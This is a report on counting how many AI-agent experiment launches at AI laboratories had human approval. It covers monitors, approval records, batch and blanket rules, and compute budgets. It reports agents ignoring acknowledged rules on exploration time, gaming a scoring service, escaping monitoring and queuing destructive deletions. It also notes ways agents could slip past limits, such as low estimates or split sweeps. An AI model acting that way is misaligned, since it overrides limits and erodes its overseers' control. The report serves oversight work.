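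By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent, such as one allowing every Python command. Since training programs are often Python scripts, such a rule could let an agent start one without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

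Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how users' approval habits change with experience. The study used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions between people and agents in Claude Code and through Anthropic's public API. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the rates for Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the rate was above 40 per cent.

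Interruptions rose from about 5 to about 9 per cent of work steps over the same range of experience. Anthropic says new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, adds that because the default settings required manual approval, part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

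CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, in the longest-running sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

On a cluster, an interruption usually comes after the launch, so if an experienced user watches closely but approves nothing in advance, 100 per cent of the agent's launches would count as unapproved.

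All of these data concern coding tools, where prompts are frequent and most actions are small. They don't measure how often researchers refuse requests to launch jobs on a cluster. Researchers might review these requests more carefully because they are rarer and the jobs cost more, or less carefully if an agent makes forty a day.

The data do not justify throwing out every click, so a click should count if the prompt displayed the full description of the launch group and the other conditions are met. A clerk should not discard a click for being too fast, because no published evidence establishes a cut-off and two clerks would choose different ones. The laboratory should instead publish the refusal rate and the median time to answer beside the share. Readers can then judge how carefully approvers reviewed the requests, for example if they accepted 400 in a row, each within two seconds.

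A software update can also change the number of clicks. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans, replacing most prompts with an automated check. If a laboratory counts clicks as approvals, its share of unapproved experiments could jump after such a change, even if its researchers were as attentive as before. The notes to the figure should give the date of any change in default settings.

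### Automated monitors

An automated monitor is a program, often a language model, that checks what agents do and can block or report it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports three measurements, one of which is how well the company oversees its agents' actions. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform, and that a monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000.

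A separate system checks the agents' activity afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000. Together, these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which roughly one in one to two million reaches a person.

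The figures cannot be used to calculate the share of experiments launched without human approval. They count decisions and transcripts, and an agent may make hundreds of decisions, such as which file to edit, for every experiment it launches. The published totals also do not separate cluster launches from everything else.

Even when the monitor did check a launch, a pass means only that the action did not trigger a block, whereas human approval means that somebody accepted the experiment and its cost and can later explain why. The check in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The thirteenth run in the arithmetic case would delete nothing and send no data anywhere, so a monitor of that kind might well let it through.

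Another reason not to count a monitor's pass as human approval is that every launched experiment will have one if the monitor must clear each agent action beforehand. A laboratory that counted passes as approvals would report an unapproved share of zero, whether its staff had read every plan or none.

Monitors are also weak at judging whether a person's consent covers a particular action, which is what matters for sign-off. Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted some earlier sign of consent, such as approval of a similar action, as permission for this one. The sample is small, and a classifier built for cluster launches might do better, but a clerk should not take a classifier's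 output as proof that a person agreed.

The case for counting monitors as oversight is still strong. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that people were supposed to catch, and that rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that auto mode had allowed.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions and another model graded the harm. Anthropic also describes an internal case in which Claude queued deletions that would have shut down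 training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, and auto mode flagged the commands before they took effect.

The other argument is that no staff could read a billion decisions a month. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that AI will detect failures in real time more effectively than people can at that volume, although somebody still has to review the alerts. They point to cybersecurity, where 71 per cent of the analysts who handle such alerts experience burnout. A laboratory that required human approval for every trivial launch could exhaust its approvers and get worse decisions on the large ones. But Anthropic itself writes that auto mode is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

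The laboratory should therefore report separately how many of the unapproved launches a monitor checked beforehand. A launch that only a monitor checked still counts toward the unapproved share. In the example, a laboratory where a monitor checked all 24 unapproved groups would be very different from one where a monitor checked none of them, though both would have the same unapproved share.

### A procedure for clerks

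The clerk takes one launch group at a time and stops at the first step that settles it.

1. Find a record of approval that the agent could not have written or altered. If there is none, the group is unapproved.
2. Check who gave the approval. If it came from an AI, a timer or a setting, the group has no specific approval. Set settings and standing rules aside for separate treatment as blanket approvals.
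3. Look for the person on the list of approvers in force that day, for launches of that kind and size. If the name is missing, the group is unapproved.
4. Compare the time at which the system saved the approval with the time at which the first run started. If the approval is later, the group is unapproved.
5. Open what the person saw. It must state the model, the data, the settings that vary, the number of runs and the limit on GPU-hours. If any item is missing, the group is unapproved.
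6. Check that the system held the launch until the person answered. If it did not, the group is unapproved. Otherwise, it is approved.

Missing information always counts against approval, and the clerk records the step at which the group failed. For groups without approval, the clerk also records whether a monitor checked the launch before it started. The clerk does not have to judge whether the approver was paying attention or whether the experiment was a good idea.

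The procedure accepts 15 of the 36 doubtful groups, assuming that the approvers were on the list and the system saved their clicks. In these 15, the approver clicked on a prompt that displayed the full description. Seven groups fail at step 2, of which 4 ran under the automatic-accept setting, 2 started after silence, and 1 was approved by an AI. The 3 groups that a researcher reviewed the next morning fail at step 4. The 8 groups approved by a click on a script's name fail at step 5, as do the 3 that rely on an opening request, because a chat message about a goal lists no runs. Including the 24 groups with nothing that might count as approval, 45 of the 60 groups have no specific approval, or 75 per cent.

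To test whether the steps are clear enough, a laboratory can have two clerks independently sort the same fifty groups. Where they disagree, it should reword the step that caused the disagreement and sort all the groups again. If it only settled the disputed cases, next month's clerks would disagree about the same things.

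## Approvals that cover many experiments: batches, blanket rules and compute budgets

The clerks' procedure leaves out standing rules because it tests whether a person approved one described experiment. Laboratories with many agents often approve a week's plan, a kind of experiment or an amount of computing instead, so one recorded approval may cover thousands of launches. Whoever produces the figure has to decide which launches each approval covers and whether those launches count as approved.

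A batch approval is a single sign-off on a listed set of experiments. A blanket approval covers a class of experiments without listing them. A compute budget lets the agent use up to a stated amount of compute on experiments it chooses.

| Form | What the approver fixes | What the agent decides | When a run falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch approval | Every experiment on the list, with its settings and size | Order and timing | It is not on the list, or its settings differ from the list |
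| Blanket approval | The limits of the class and how long the rule lasts | Which experiments to launch, and how many | It lies beyond a limit, or starts after the rule expires |
| Compute budget | A total, a period and usually a purpose | Which experiments to launch, how many and how large | It would cost more than is left, or breaks another condition |

### Batches

Suppose the researcher in the arithmetic case approves a plan that lists three launch groups: the sweep of twelve training runs, the twelve evaluations, and three runs on a model twice the size, at whichever learning rate has scored best. Each group meets the conditions for a specific approval because the researcher has seen a full description of it, even though the researcher clicked only once. Whether an approval is a batch depends on the unit. Approving the sweep alone covers twelve experiments if the laboratory counts runs,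 and one if it counts launch groups.

The plan gives no learning rate for the larger model, but those three runs are still on the list because the scores will determine the rate, leaving the agent nothing to decide. "Follow up whatever looks promising" would not be a listed item, because two agents with the same scores might follow up in different ways. A clerk can test an item by trying to write down the next run from the plan and the earlier results. If the clerk has to ask the agent, the run was not on the list.

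The thirteenth training run, which the agent added, was not on the approved list, so it forms an unapproved launch group of its own, although the researcher might well have agreed to it. If the agent had launched it in the same command as the twelve listed runs, it would belong to the sweep's group and make the whole group unapproved, but it would add only one to the count of unapproved runs. This rule is strict, but if a group counted as approved whenever most of its runs were on the list, an agent could add unlisted runs to a large sweep and the group would still count as approved.

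To check a changed run, the clerk compares its configuration file with the plan. The run falls outside the plan if any setting listed there differs, but a new output folder or a different machine does not matter. A run also falls outside the plan if the agent lowered its learning rate to keep it from failing. A laboratory that finds this too strict can write the repair into the plan, for example by stating that the agent may halve the learning rate once if training becomes unstable. The plan should also name the version of the code.

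An agent that skips some of the runs in an approved plan still launches only approved runs. The researcher will want to know about the omission, because using one random start for each learning rate instead of three, for example, weakens the result.

### Blanket approvals

A blanket approval might, for example, allow one team's agents until 30 June to launch evaluations of the team's own models without asking, at up to 50 GPU-hours for each launch group. The approver has decided what kind of experiment may run and how large it may be, but the agents decide how many to launch and what to test.

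A clerk has to be able to tell from recorded facts whether each launch falls within the approved class. The model, the dataset, the kind of program and the GPU-hours all work as boundaries. "Small exploratory experiments" does not, because the agent's own description would decide whether an experiment qualified. A precise boundary can still be in the wrong place, as with the Claude Code rules that allow every Python command.

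A size limit should apply to the launch group, so that an agent cannot avoid it by splitting a large sweep into small jobs. Even then, an agent can launch one group after another, choosing each after reading the last result. If the rule limits each group to 50 GPU-hours but sets no limit on the total, 900 groups a month could use up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

Some classes can grow even if no one edits the rule. For example, "the team's own models" might refer to three small models when the approver signs, but include a far larger one a few months later. Naming the models, or limiting the class to those that existed on the day of approval, prevents this.

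A standing rule takes no effort to keep, so it can easily outlast the reasons for it. The person who signed it may have left, or the laboratory may have moved its agents to a more capable model. A rule should therefore have an expiry date and lapse early if the laboratory changes the agents' model. A launch group is covered if its first run starts before the rule expires. If a rule expires at midnight on 30 June, a sweep that started at noon that day stays covered until it ends, but a job still in the queue at midnight is not covered. A nightly pipeline needs a valid rule at the start of each reporting period. Someone must explicitly approve each renewal, so a rule that renews unless somebody objects does not qualify. A late renewal does not cover launches made after the old rule expired and before the new approval.

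Only a person who can approve the wider class of launches may extend a rule to cover it. Someone who can approve launches of up to 100 GPU-hours cannot extend a rule to launches of 500 GPU-hours. The laboratory should record the change as a new, dated approval and keep the rule in a file that agents cannot edit.

No AI should be able to waive the rule either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on research questions by themselves and barred them from writing up their results during the first 48 hours so that they would explore for longer. A subagent could lift the bar by rating the exploration as sufficient. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on and later ignored them. These rules concerned writing, not launches,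 but a limit on launches that exists only in an agent's instructions might work no better. Having the scheduler refuse launches outside the class is safer.

An automatic-accept setting doesn't count even as a blanket approval, because it sets no limits that a launch could be checked against and accepts launches too large for the researcher to approve.

### Compute budgets

A compute budget adds a total to a blanket approval. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 2,000 GPU-hours for 1 to 14 March, to study how the learning rate affects arithmetic in one named small model, with no launch group above 600 GPU-hours. The ledger might look like this:

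| Date | Event | GPU-hours | Left | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Sweep of twelve training runs | 576 | 1,424 | Yes |
| 2 March | Twelve evaluations | 6 | 1,418 | Yes |
| 3 March | Thirteenth training run | 48 | 1,370 | Yes |
| 5 March | Two subagents launch ten groups each | 900 | 470 | Yes |
| 8 March | Training run on a larger model | 300 | 170 | No, wrong model |
| 10 March | Sweep of eight runs | 384 | −214 | No, too little left |
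| 11 March | Researcher adds 600 GPU-hours | | 386 | |
| 12 March | Five runs, expected to use 240 | 300 | 86 | Yes, with an overrun |
| 15 March | Twelve evaluations | 6 | 80 | No, too late |

The agent and its subagents launched 27 groups. Two human decisions, the original grant and the addition on 11 March, approved a budget that covers 24 of them. The budget covers the thirteenth run, which was unapproved under the batch plan.

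The ceiling should be in a unit that the experiments use up. A limit on spending for an AI company's API, the service through which programs send requests to its models, restricts the agent's own reasoning, but an agent needs very little reasoning to launch a very large training run. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that each had separate limits on model use, outside computing and time. A company that reports only the model-use limit reveals little about how much its agents could experiment.

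The time window keeps unspent GPU-hours from becoming permanent permission. On 15 March the agent still had 80 GPU-hours left, but the researcher had not agreed to experiments after the 14th. The permitted purpose limits what the approval covers, as the boundary of a class does, and should be defined by recorded facts wherever possible. The clerk could exclude the larger model on 8 March because the purpose was "arithmetic in this model"; "research on learning rates" would have let it in.

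The limit on the size of a single run stops an agent from using the whole budget on one launch. As with blanket approvals, the limit should apply to the launch group.

Drawdown means subtracting each launch from the total. The ledger should subtract the expected GPU-hours at launch and replace them with the actual figure when the runs end. If it subtracted only finished work, four subagents that each saw 470 GPU-hours left could each start a 400 GPU-hour job at the same moment and together use 1,600. It should also subtract launches the budget doesn't cover, such as the run on the larger model. Otherwise an agent could use any amount of compute on forbidden experiments and still appear to have its full allowance.

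An approver can't easily predict from a budget's size how quickly an agent will spend it. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 of API credit. Two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had spent less than half of it after six days. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different software framework, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Approving $3,000 could therefore mean agreeing to very different amounts of activity.

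A laboratory could also limit the number of launches. Anthropic reports some evidence on such limits from a project in which its agents sent predictions to a scoring service and sometimes gamed the score. Under any practical cap on submissions, the agents rationed them and still used the same tricks. Only a cap of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work suppressed the tricks. A cap on launches would probably also affect how many experiments agents start more than what they try in them.

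A top-up is a new approval and needs its own approver, time and amount. The 600 GPU-hours added on 11 March do not retroactively approve the sweep of 10 March, which started when too little of the budget was left. The approver also needs authority to approve the new total. If a laboratory requires a second person above 1,000 GPU-hours, one researcher must not be able to reach 2,000 through five additions of 400. Automatic monthly top-ups turn a budget into a standing rule, so they need an expiry date.

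When an agent passes part of its budget to a subagent, the purpose, the window and the limit on a single run should pass along with it, and the parts must not add up to more than the agent has. The transfer uses no GPU-hours and is not a new human approval, so a clerk has to trace the budget back to a person, which may take several steps. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system with ten thousand agents in which lab heads, themselves agents, compete for computing power through proposals, review and grants. A human "mayor" allocates resources but assigns no tasks. A launch in such a system traces back through a grant to the mayor, who set the amounts but did not choose the experiments.

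An overrun happens when a launch that fitted the budget uses more compute than expected. The five runs of 12 March fitted when they started, and it would be odd for a slow machine to make them unapproved afterwards. But an agent could also get a compute-heavy experiment through by giving a low estimate. A fixed tolerance deals with both problems, for example by counting a launch as covered if it exceeds its estimate by no more than 25%. The runs of 12 March fall just within that tolerance. The scheduler can also stop a job when it reaches its limit.

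### Whether a covered experiment is approved

Experiments approved in a batch clearly have sign-off, because somebody saw each description. Under a blanket approval or compute budget, a person accepted a class of experiments, but nobody saw the individual experiment. Such a launch is still covered if it falls within a valid approval or budget.

The argument for calling covered launches approved is that they have every other part of a valid sign-off, since a person with authority agreed beforehand, could have refused, and left a record. Organisations often delegate this way. If a research director gives a team 100,000 GPU-hours for a quarter, few people would say that the team ran its experiments without permission. An approver can also set the topic of the research. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent chooses its own research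 questions within an area that a person sets in one or two sentences. Over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the topics of the candidate questions and finished papers. This was not a controlled test, but it suggests that a person who approves a theme influences the research that follows.

The comparison with the research director is weaker than it looks, because an agent may spend its budget on experiments that no person knows about before they start, whereas someone on a human team chooses each one. The system that Asaria and colleagues describe is an extreme case. They asked the agents only to improve the pretraining of language models, the long first stage of training. One lab reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing, though the labs that tested the result do not yet agree on it. The person who allocated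 the computing power had not approved that experiment in any detail. Counting covered launches as approved would also let a company bring its unapproved share to zero by signing one sufficiently broad rule.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10,000 GPU-hours with no other conditions. It could use the whole budget on one training run, or on a thousand runs of 10 GPU-hours, deciding on each one separately. Suppose also that people specifically approved 1,000 other agent launches in the same month.

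| How the agent spends the budget | Unapproved share if covered launches count as approved | Unapproved share if they count as unapproved |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10,000 GPU-hours | 0 per cent | 0.1 per cent (1 of 1,001) |
| A thousand runs of 10 GPU-hours | 0 per cent | 50 per cent (1,000 of 2,000) |

Calling the single large run approved is hard to defend. The budget saved the approver only the few minutes it would have taken to read one description, and it let 10,000 GPU-hours go to an experiment that nobody had seen. Counting the run as unapproved is right but barely affects the share.

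The thousand small runs raise the opposite problem. Reading their descriptions at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and an approver would probably stop paying attention long before the end. A person could sensibly decide that runs this small aren't worth reading, and counting all thousand as unapproved ignores that decision. But the agent still made a thousand choices about what to try, and anyone who wants to know how much of the research people follow would want those choices counted.

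A limit on the size of any single run removes the worst case. If the budget capped each launch group at 500 GPU-hours, the run of 10,000 would be unapproved on either view, and the disagreement would concern only launches that somebody had decided were too small to check one by one.

Launches covered by a batch approval, blanket rule or compute budget should be counted as approved if the figure is meant to show whether agents did anything that people had not permitted, but not if it is meant to show how often a person knew of an experiment before it started. Most requests for such figures come from people who worry about the second question. GovAI's definition of oversight, for instance, requires understanding the research process as well as controlling it.

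Covered launches should therefore count as unapproved in the main figure, and the laboratory should publish their number separately so that readers can recalculate the share with them counted as approved. It should also state how many human decisions covered them, because "24 covered launches under two approvals" is more informative than either percentage.

Other fields that approve in bulk also count what happens under each approval. In Britain, a project licence for animal research covers a programme of work, but the official statistics count individual procedures. US reports on foreign-intelligence surveillance count targets, although a single certification can cover a great many of them. Many IT departments approve routine system changes, which they call "standard changes", once by type and then treat each change of that type as fully authorised. This suits changes that staff have made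 many times and documented in advance. It is less suitable for an experiment that an agent has just thought of, even if the experiment uses little compute.

### Two public cases

Kirgis and colleagues took the main research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. The papers' authors wrote the questions and helped set the budgets. Besides the API credit, each agent received credit for renting GPUs, its own computer and 120 hours, which the researchers later extended by 24.

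The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and the two projects used just over a third and about 40 per cent of their API credit. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives figures of $1,130 and $1,235, which match those shares if they are the amounts spent. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the research team, the agents could monitor their spending and the team had urged them to use up the budget. The unspent credit doesn't change the score, because a budget covers a launch whether or not it runs out, but it does mean that the API ceiling did not determine how many experiments took place.

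Each agent had one clear human approval, when it was given the question and resources at the start. The researchers intervened three times after that, to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable paper. Only the extension gave permission for more experiments. The agents had already handed in drafts listing what they would do with more time, and the researchers extended the deadline partly so that they could do it. The extension comes close to a batch approval, and would be one if the lists described the runs fully enough, with models, data, settings and GPU-hours. Otherwise it only gave the agents more time. One agent used the extra day to test a new method for nine hours on three GPUs, or 27 GPU-hours.

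If covered launches count as unapproved, the unapproved share is 100 per cent for each project, or slightly less if some of the final experiments qualify as a batch. If they count as approved, the share is zero, provided that everything stayed within the limits. An outsider could not confirm that, because Kirgis and colleagues do not state the size of the GPU credit. It is also debatable whether every experiment served the approved purpose. The agent working on tabular data had to design a detector. It considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. A clerk should probably accept the later experiments as part of the same question, although the people who wrote the question had not asked for a paper arguing this.

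The score of 100 per cent is not a criticism of this study, because the researchers wanted to see what agents could do alone and documented every intervention for that reason. They also spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, which is far closer supervision than most agents receive, but they did this only after the experiments had been launched.

In the second, much larger case, alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, hosted 936 agents from 35 laboratories from 19 August to 12 November 2026. The agents produced 936 studies. Times Higher Education reports that people selected broad research themes, while agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. People also supplied the computing power and set budgets for model use, according to iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*.

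Each approval set a theme and a spending limit without describing a particular experiment. The number of approvals is uncertain. If every laboratory chose one theme and one limit for all its agents, 35 approvals covered 936 studies, or about 27 studies each. If the laboratories chose them separately for each agent, there were 936 approvals, roughly one per study. Even then, one approval would usually have covered several launches, because a study can contain many launch groups.

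| | One agent in the Kirgis study | The alphaXiv project |
|---|---|---|
| What people fixed | The question, API and GPU credit, the deadline | Broad themes, models, spending limits |
| Covering approvals | 1, plus an extension | Between 35 and 936, on the assumptions above |
| Known specific approvals | None, unless the extension qualifies | None |
| Unapproved share, covered launches unapproved | 100 per cent or slightly less | Up to 100 per cent |
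| Unapproved share, covered launches approved | 0 per cent if all stayed within the limits | 0 per cent if all stayed within the limits |

For alphaXiv, 100 per cent is an upper bound because some researchers may have read and accepted their agents' plans before launch. An agent that chooses a design can still ask for approval. The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới reports in *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* that the laboratories stated how much people had intervened, and that nobody had fully checked these statements.

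The zero is also doubtful because agents checked one another's work. One laboratory set up a journal in which agents reviewed papers and reran the experiments behind them. Báo Mới reports that the principal conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases when agents' main criticisms were tested with code and data. Rerunning someone else's experiment is a launch, and it falls outside the budget if the reviewing agent's laboratory approved only a theme such as language-model training. A clerk could count these launches as covered only after finding that the laboratory had included reviewing among the permitted purposes.

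## Matching launches to approvals in the records

A clerk can tell whether an approval covered a launch only if the laboratory recorded both and some detail links the two records. Launches may be recorded in the scheduler and approvals in a form or chat program, so most of the work is joining the two lists.

### What each record must contain

| Launch record | What the clerk uses it for |
|---|---|
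| Job | Finding the work in the scheduler's records |
| Parent job | Tracing a job back to the pipeline or program that started it |
| Launch group | Collecting all the runs that one decision set off |
| Launcher identity | Telling a person's account from an agent's |
| Agent session | Finding the agent's log and the person who gave it the task |
| Model | Checking the model under training or test, and the one that drives the agent |
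| Purpose | Separating training, evaluation and other work, and naming the topic |
| GPU-hours | Comparing expected and actual use with the limits |
| Time | Fixing when the job entered the queue and when it started |

| Approval record | What the clerk uses it for |
|---|---|
| Approver | Checking the name against the list of approvers |
| Time | Confirming that the system saved the approval before the launch |
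| Text shown | Seeing what the approver saw |
| Scope | Identifying the launch group, class or purpose that the approval covers |
| Limits | Checking the size of each group and the total |
| Expiry | Finding out when a standing rule or budget ended |

Purpose is the least reliable of these fields if the agent fills it in, so a script should derive it from the configuration file.

Matching is easiest if the submission tool creates the launch group's identifier when the agent proposes the work, so that both the approval and the jobs can include it. The tool can also save a fingerprint of the configuration file, a short code that changes whenever the file changes. If the fingerprints in the approval and job records match, the agent ran the file that the approver accepted.

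Coding agents already log some of the information needed for this matching. The activity logs that Anthropic documents for its agent software record the source of each decision to accept or reject an action as a configuration setting, a hook (a script that runs automatically at set points) or the user, whose approval can be temporary or permanent. A clerk can therefore separate temporary approvals, which may be specific to one launch, from permanent ones, which are standing approvals, and from automatic decisions. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, describes similar logs for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which separate the user's decisions from those of the configuration. The clerk still needs the text the user saw on the screen when approving the action.

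*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes telling policymakers how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments at their own discretion. A company could calculate this from its approval records by adding up the budgets in force, provided that its standing rules also limit total use.

### The matching procedure

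The clerk or a script goes through the launch groups in the order their first runs started, because one launch can use up the budget that the next one needs.

1. List the approvals in force, meaning those that the system had saved before the first run started and that had not yet expired.
2. Remove any approval whose scope leaves out the group's model, purpose or settings, or whose approver lacked authority. A specific or batch approval must also pass the clerks' other checks, including the check on what the approver saw.
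3. Remove any approval whose size limit the group exceeds, and any budget with fewer GPU-hours left than the group expects to use.
4. Assign the group to the most specific approval that remains, in the order specific, batch, blanket, budget.
5. If no approval remains, mark the group as unmatched.
6. Subtract the group's GPU-hours from the agent's budget if the budget is its match or if it has no match.

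A group with its own specific approval does not reduce the budget, because the approver accepted that cost separately.

Suppose an agent works under three approvals. A researcher has approved one described sweep. A standing rule permits evaluations of up to 50 GPU-hours per launch group until the end of June. A budget allows 600 GPU-hours of experiments on one small model from 1 to 14 June. All the launches below use that model.

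| Launch | GPU-hours | Approvals that fit | Match | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June, the described sweep | 576 | Specific approval, budget | Specific approval | 600 |
| 3 June, evaluations | 40 | Standing rule, budget | Standing rule | 600 |
| 5 June, a second sweep | 576 | Budget | Budget | 24 |
| 6 June, one training run | 48 | None | Unmatched | −24 |

If the clerk had charged the evaluations to the budget, only 560 GPU-hours would have remained on 5 June and the second sweep would have matched no approval. The main figure would still be 75 per cent, since covered launches count as unapproved there, but the number of covered launches would fall from two to one. The laboratory should therefore settle the matching order before it counts and keep to it.

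### Where the matching fails

Shared credentials are the most damaging fault, because they change which launches enter the fraction. Suppose agents launched 1,000 groups, of which 400 had no approval. If 200 of those 400 ran under researchers' own accounts and the clerk took them for human launches, the measured share without approval would be 200 out of 800, or 25 per cent instead of 40. If the 200 hidden launches had all been approved, the measured share would be 50 per cent. Whether the measured share is too low or too high depends on which launches are hidden.

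A clerk can identify some of the jobs that agents launched by comparing the scheduler's submission times with the agent's command log. If an agent ran a submission command at 14:03:07 and a job from the same account entered the queue one second later, the agent almost certainly launched it. The comparison misses jobs that an agent scheduled to start hours later, unless the parent job can be traced to the agent. A logged prompt is poor evidence that a person was present. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's event for a submitted prompt also fires on turns that the software starts by itself.

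When a researcher approves a launch in chat, the logs may not show it. For example, an agent may describe a sweep with its models, settings and GPU-hours, and the researcher may type "Yes, run them". According to Vaughan, Codex logs the length of each prompt but hides the content by default. The security company Panther notes that Claude Code's exported logs also redact prompt text unless someone turns on prompt logging. "Yes, run them" and "No, stop them" both have thirteen characters, so a clerk with only the length cannot tell an approval from a refusal. Recording all prompts would solve this but would also store a lot of unrelated conversation. A button that saves the agent's description and the researcher's answer avoids the problem.

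Even readable messages can be hard to match to launches. If an agent proposes three sweeps in one thread and the researcher replies "go for it", the clerk cannot tell whether the reply covers one sweep or all three. A group identifier in the reply would show which sweeps the researcher approved.

Some approvals are recorded after the launch, for example when a researcher fills in a week's forms on Friday afternoon. Comparing each form's save time with the launch time identifies them. A cluster of approvals saved within a few minutes is a warning sign that people treat the forms as a formality.

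Edits to old approvals are harder to spot. Suppose a standing rule allows 50 GPU-hours per group, and a launch on 12 June breaks it by using 300. On 20 June somebody raises the limit to 500. If the system keeps only the latest version of the rule, the clerk will compare the launch with the new limit and record a match. The system should keep every version with its date.

Jobs outside the tracked cluster may leave no launch record. Agents can run them on rented GPUs, as in the Kirgis study, or on a desktop workstation. The monitoring that companies report has similar gaps. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform and that OpenAI reports monitoring its models in most, but not all, deployment settings. They also cite cases in which agents escaped monitoring.

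Cloud bills provide a rough check on whether the launch records are complete. If a provider charged for 12,000 GPU-hours in a month and the launch records account for 9,500, the other 2,500 could come from idle machines that someone forgot to switch off, a single large experiment, or fifty launch groups of 50 GPU-hours each. The bill alone therefore can't show how many launches to add to the count.

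Faulty setup can cause gaps too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code exports its activity logs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data, once someone configures it. A clerk should compare the machines that send logs with those where agents work, because an unconfigured machine sends nothing and so looks idle.

### Launches without a readable record

Under the clerks' procedure, missing information counts against approval. That rule is safe for a single launch, but a laboratory that loses many records should show how much of its figure depends on the rule. Suppose agents launched 2,000 groups. The records show that 1,830 had approval and 10 did not. The other 160 have no readable record because a storage fault destroyed several days of approvals.

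At one extreme, people had approved all 160, and the share is 10 out of 2,000, or 0.5 per cent. At the other, nobody had approved any of them, and the share is 170 out of 2,000, or 8.5 per cent. The true share lies between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent, and no statistical method can narrow this range without further information or an assumption. In general:

lowest share = known unapproved ÷ all launches

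highest share = (known unapproved + unreadable) ÷ all launches

Leaving out the 160 launches without records and dividing 10 by 1,840 gives 0.54 per cent. This rate holds for all the launches only if those 160 resemble the others. That may be a fair assumption if a disk failure lost the records, because the failure would not depend on whether anybody approved the experiments. It is much less plausible if a team never set up the approval form or an agent avoided it. The laboratory should state why the records are missing and publish both ends of the range.

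Recovering missing records narrows the range more than any adjustment. If a backup restores 120 of the 160 missing records, and 2 of those launches had no approval, the range shrinks to between 0.6 and 2.6 per cent.

Missing launch records widen the range further because they also change the denominator. If the laboratory estimates from the bills that there were another 100 launches outside the cluster, with no evidence of whether they were approved, the highest share becomes 270 out of 2,100, or about 12.9 per cent, while the lowest barely changes. Because the figure of 100 is itself a guess, the laboratory should report this calculation separately from the first.

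### Sorting unstructured records with a language model

Many records don't fit into structured fields. A job may be named something like "test_final_2" and have no stated purpose, and the only trace of its approval may be a forty-message conversation. People can read a few hundred of these records, but not a million. A classifier, a program that assigns each item to a category, can do the first sorting. A language model can act as the classifier if it is given the records and written definitions of the categories.

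Metric 12 in Chan and colleagues' list is a starting point. It would measure how a company divides its computing power among pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal use of models by coding and research agents, and service to customers. A growing share for internal use, especially compared with service to customers, could be a sign that AI is doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high because companies probably already track their computing power closely to control costs. They think the main difficulty is deciding which category each use belongs to, and they suggest one classifier to tag jobs submitted to a cluster and another to tag internal agent or chat logs.

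Metric 12 measures computing power, not approvals, so the classifiers would need different categories for this count. The first could separate training and evaluation from file copying and other work that isn't an experiment. Where shared accounts make it unclear who launched a job, it could also estimate whether an agent did. The second could identify messages in which a person approved a described experiment.

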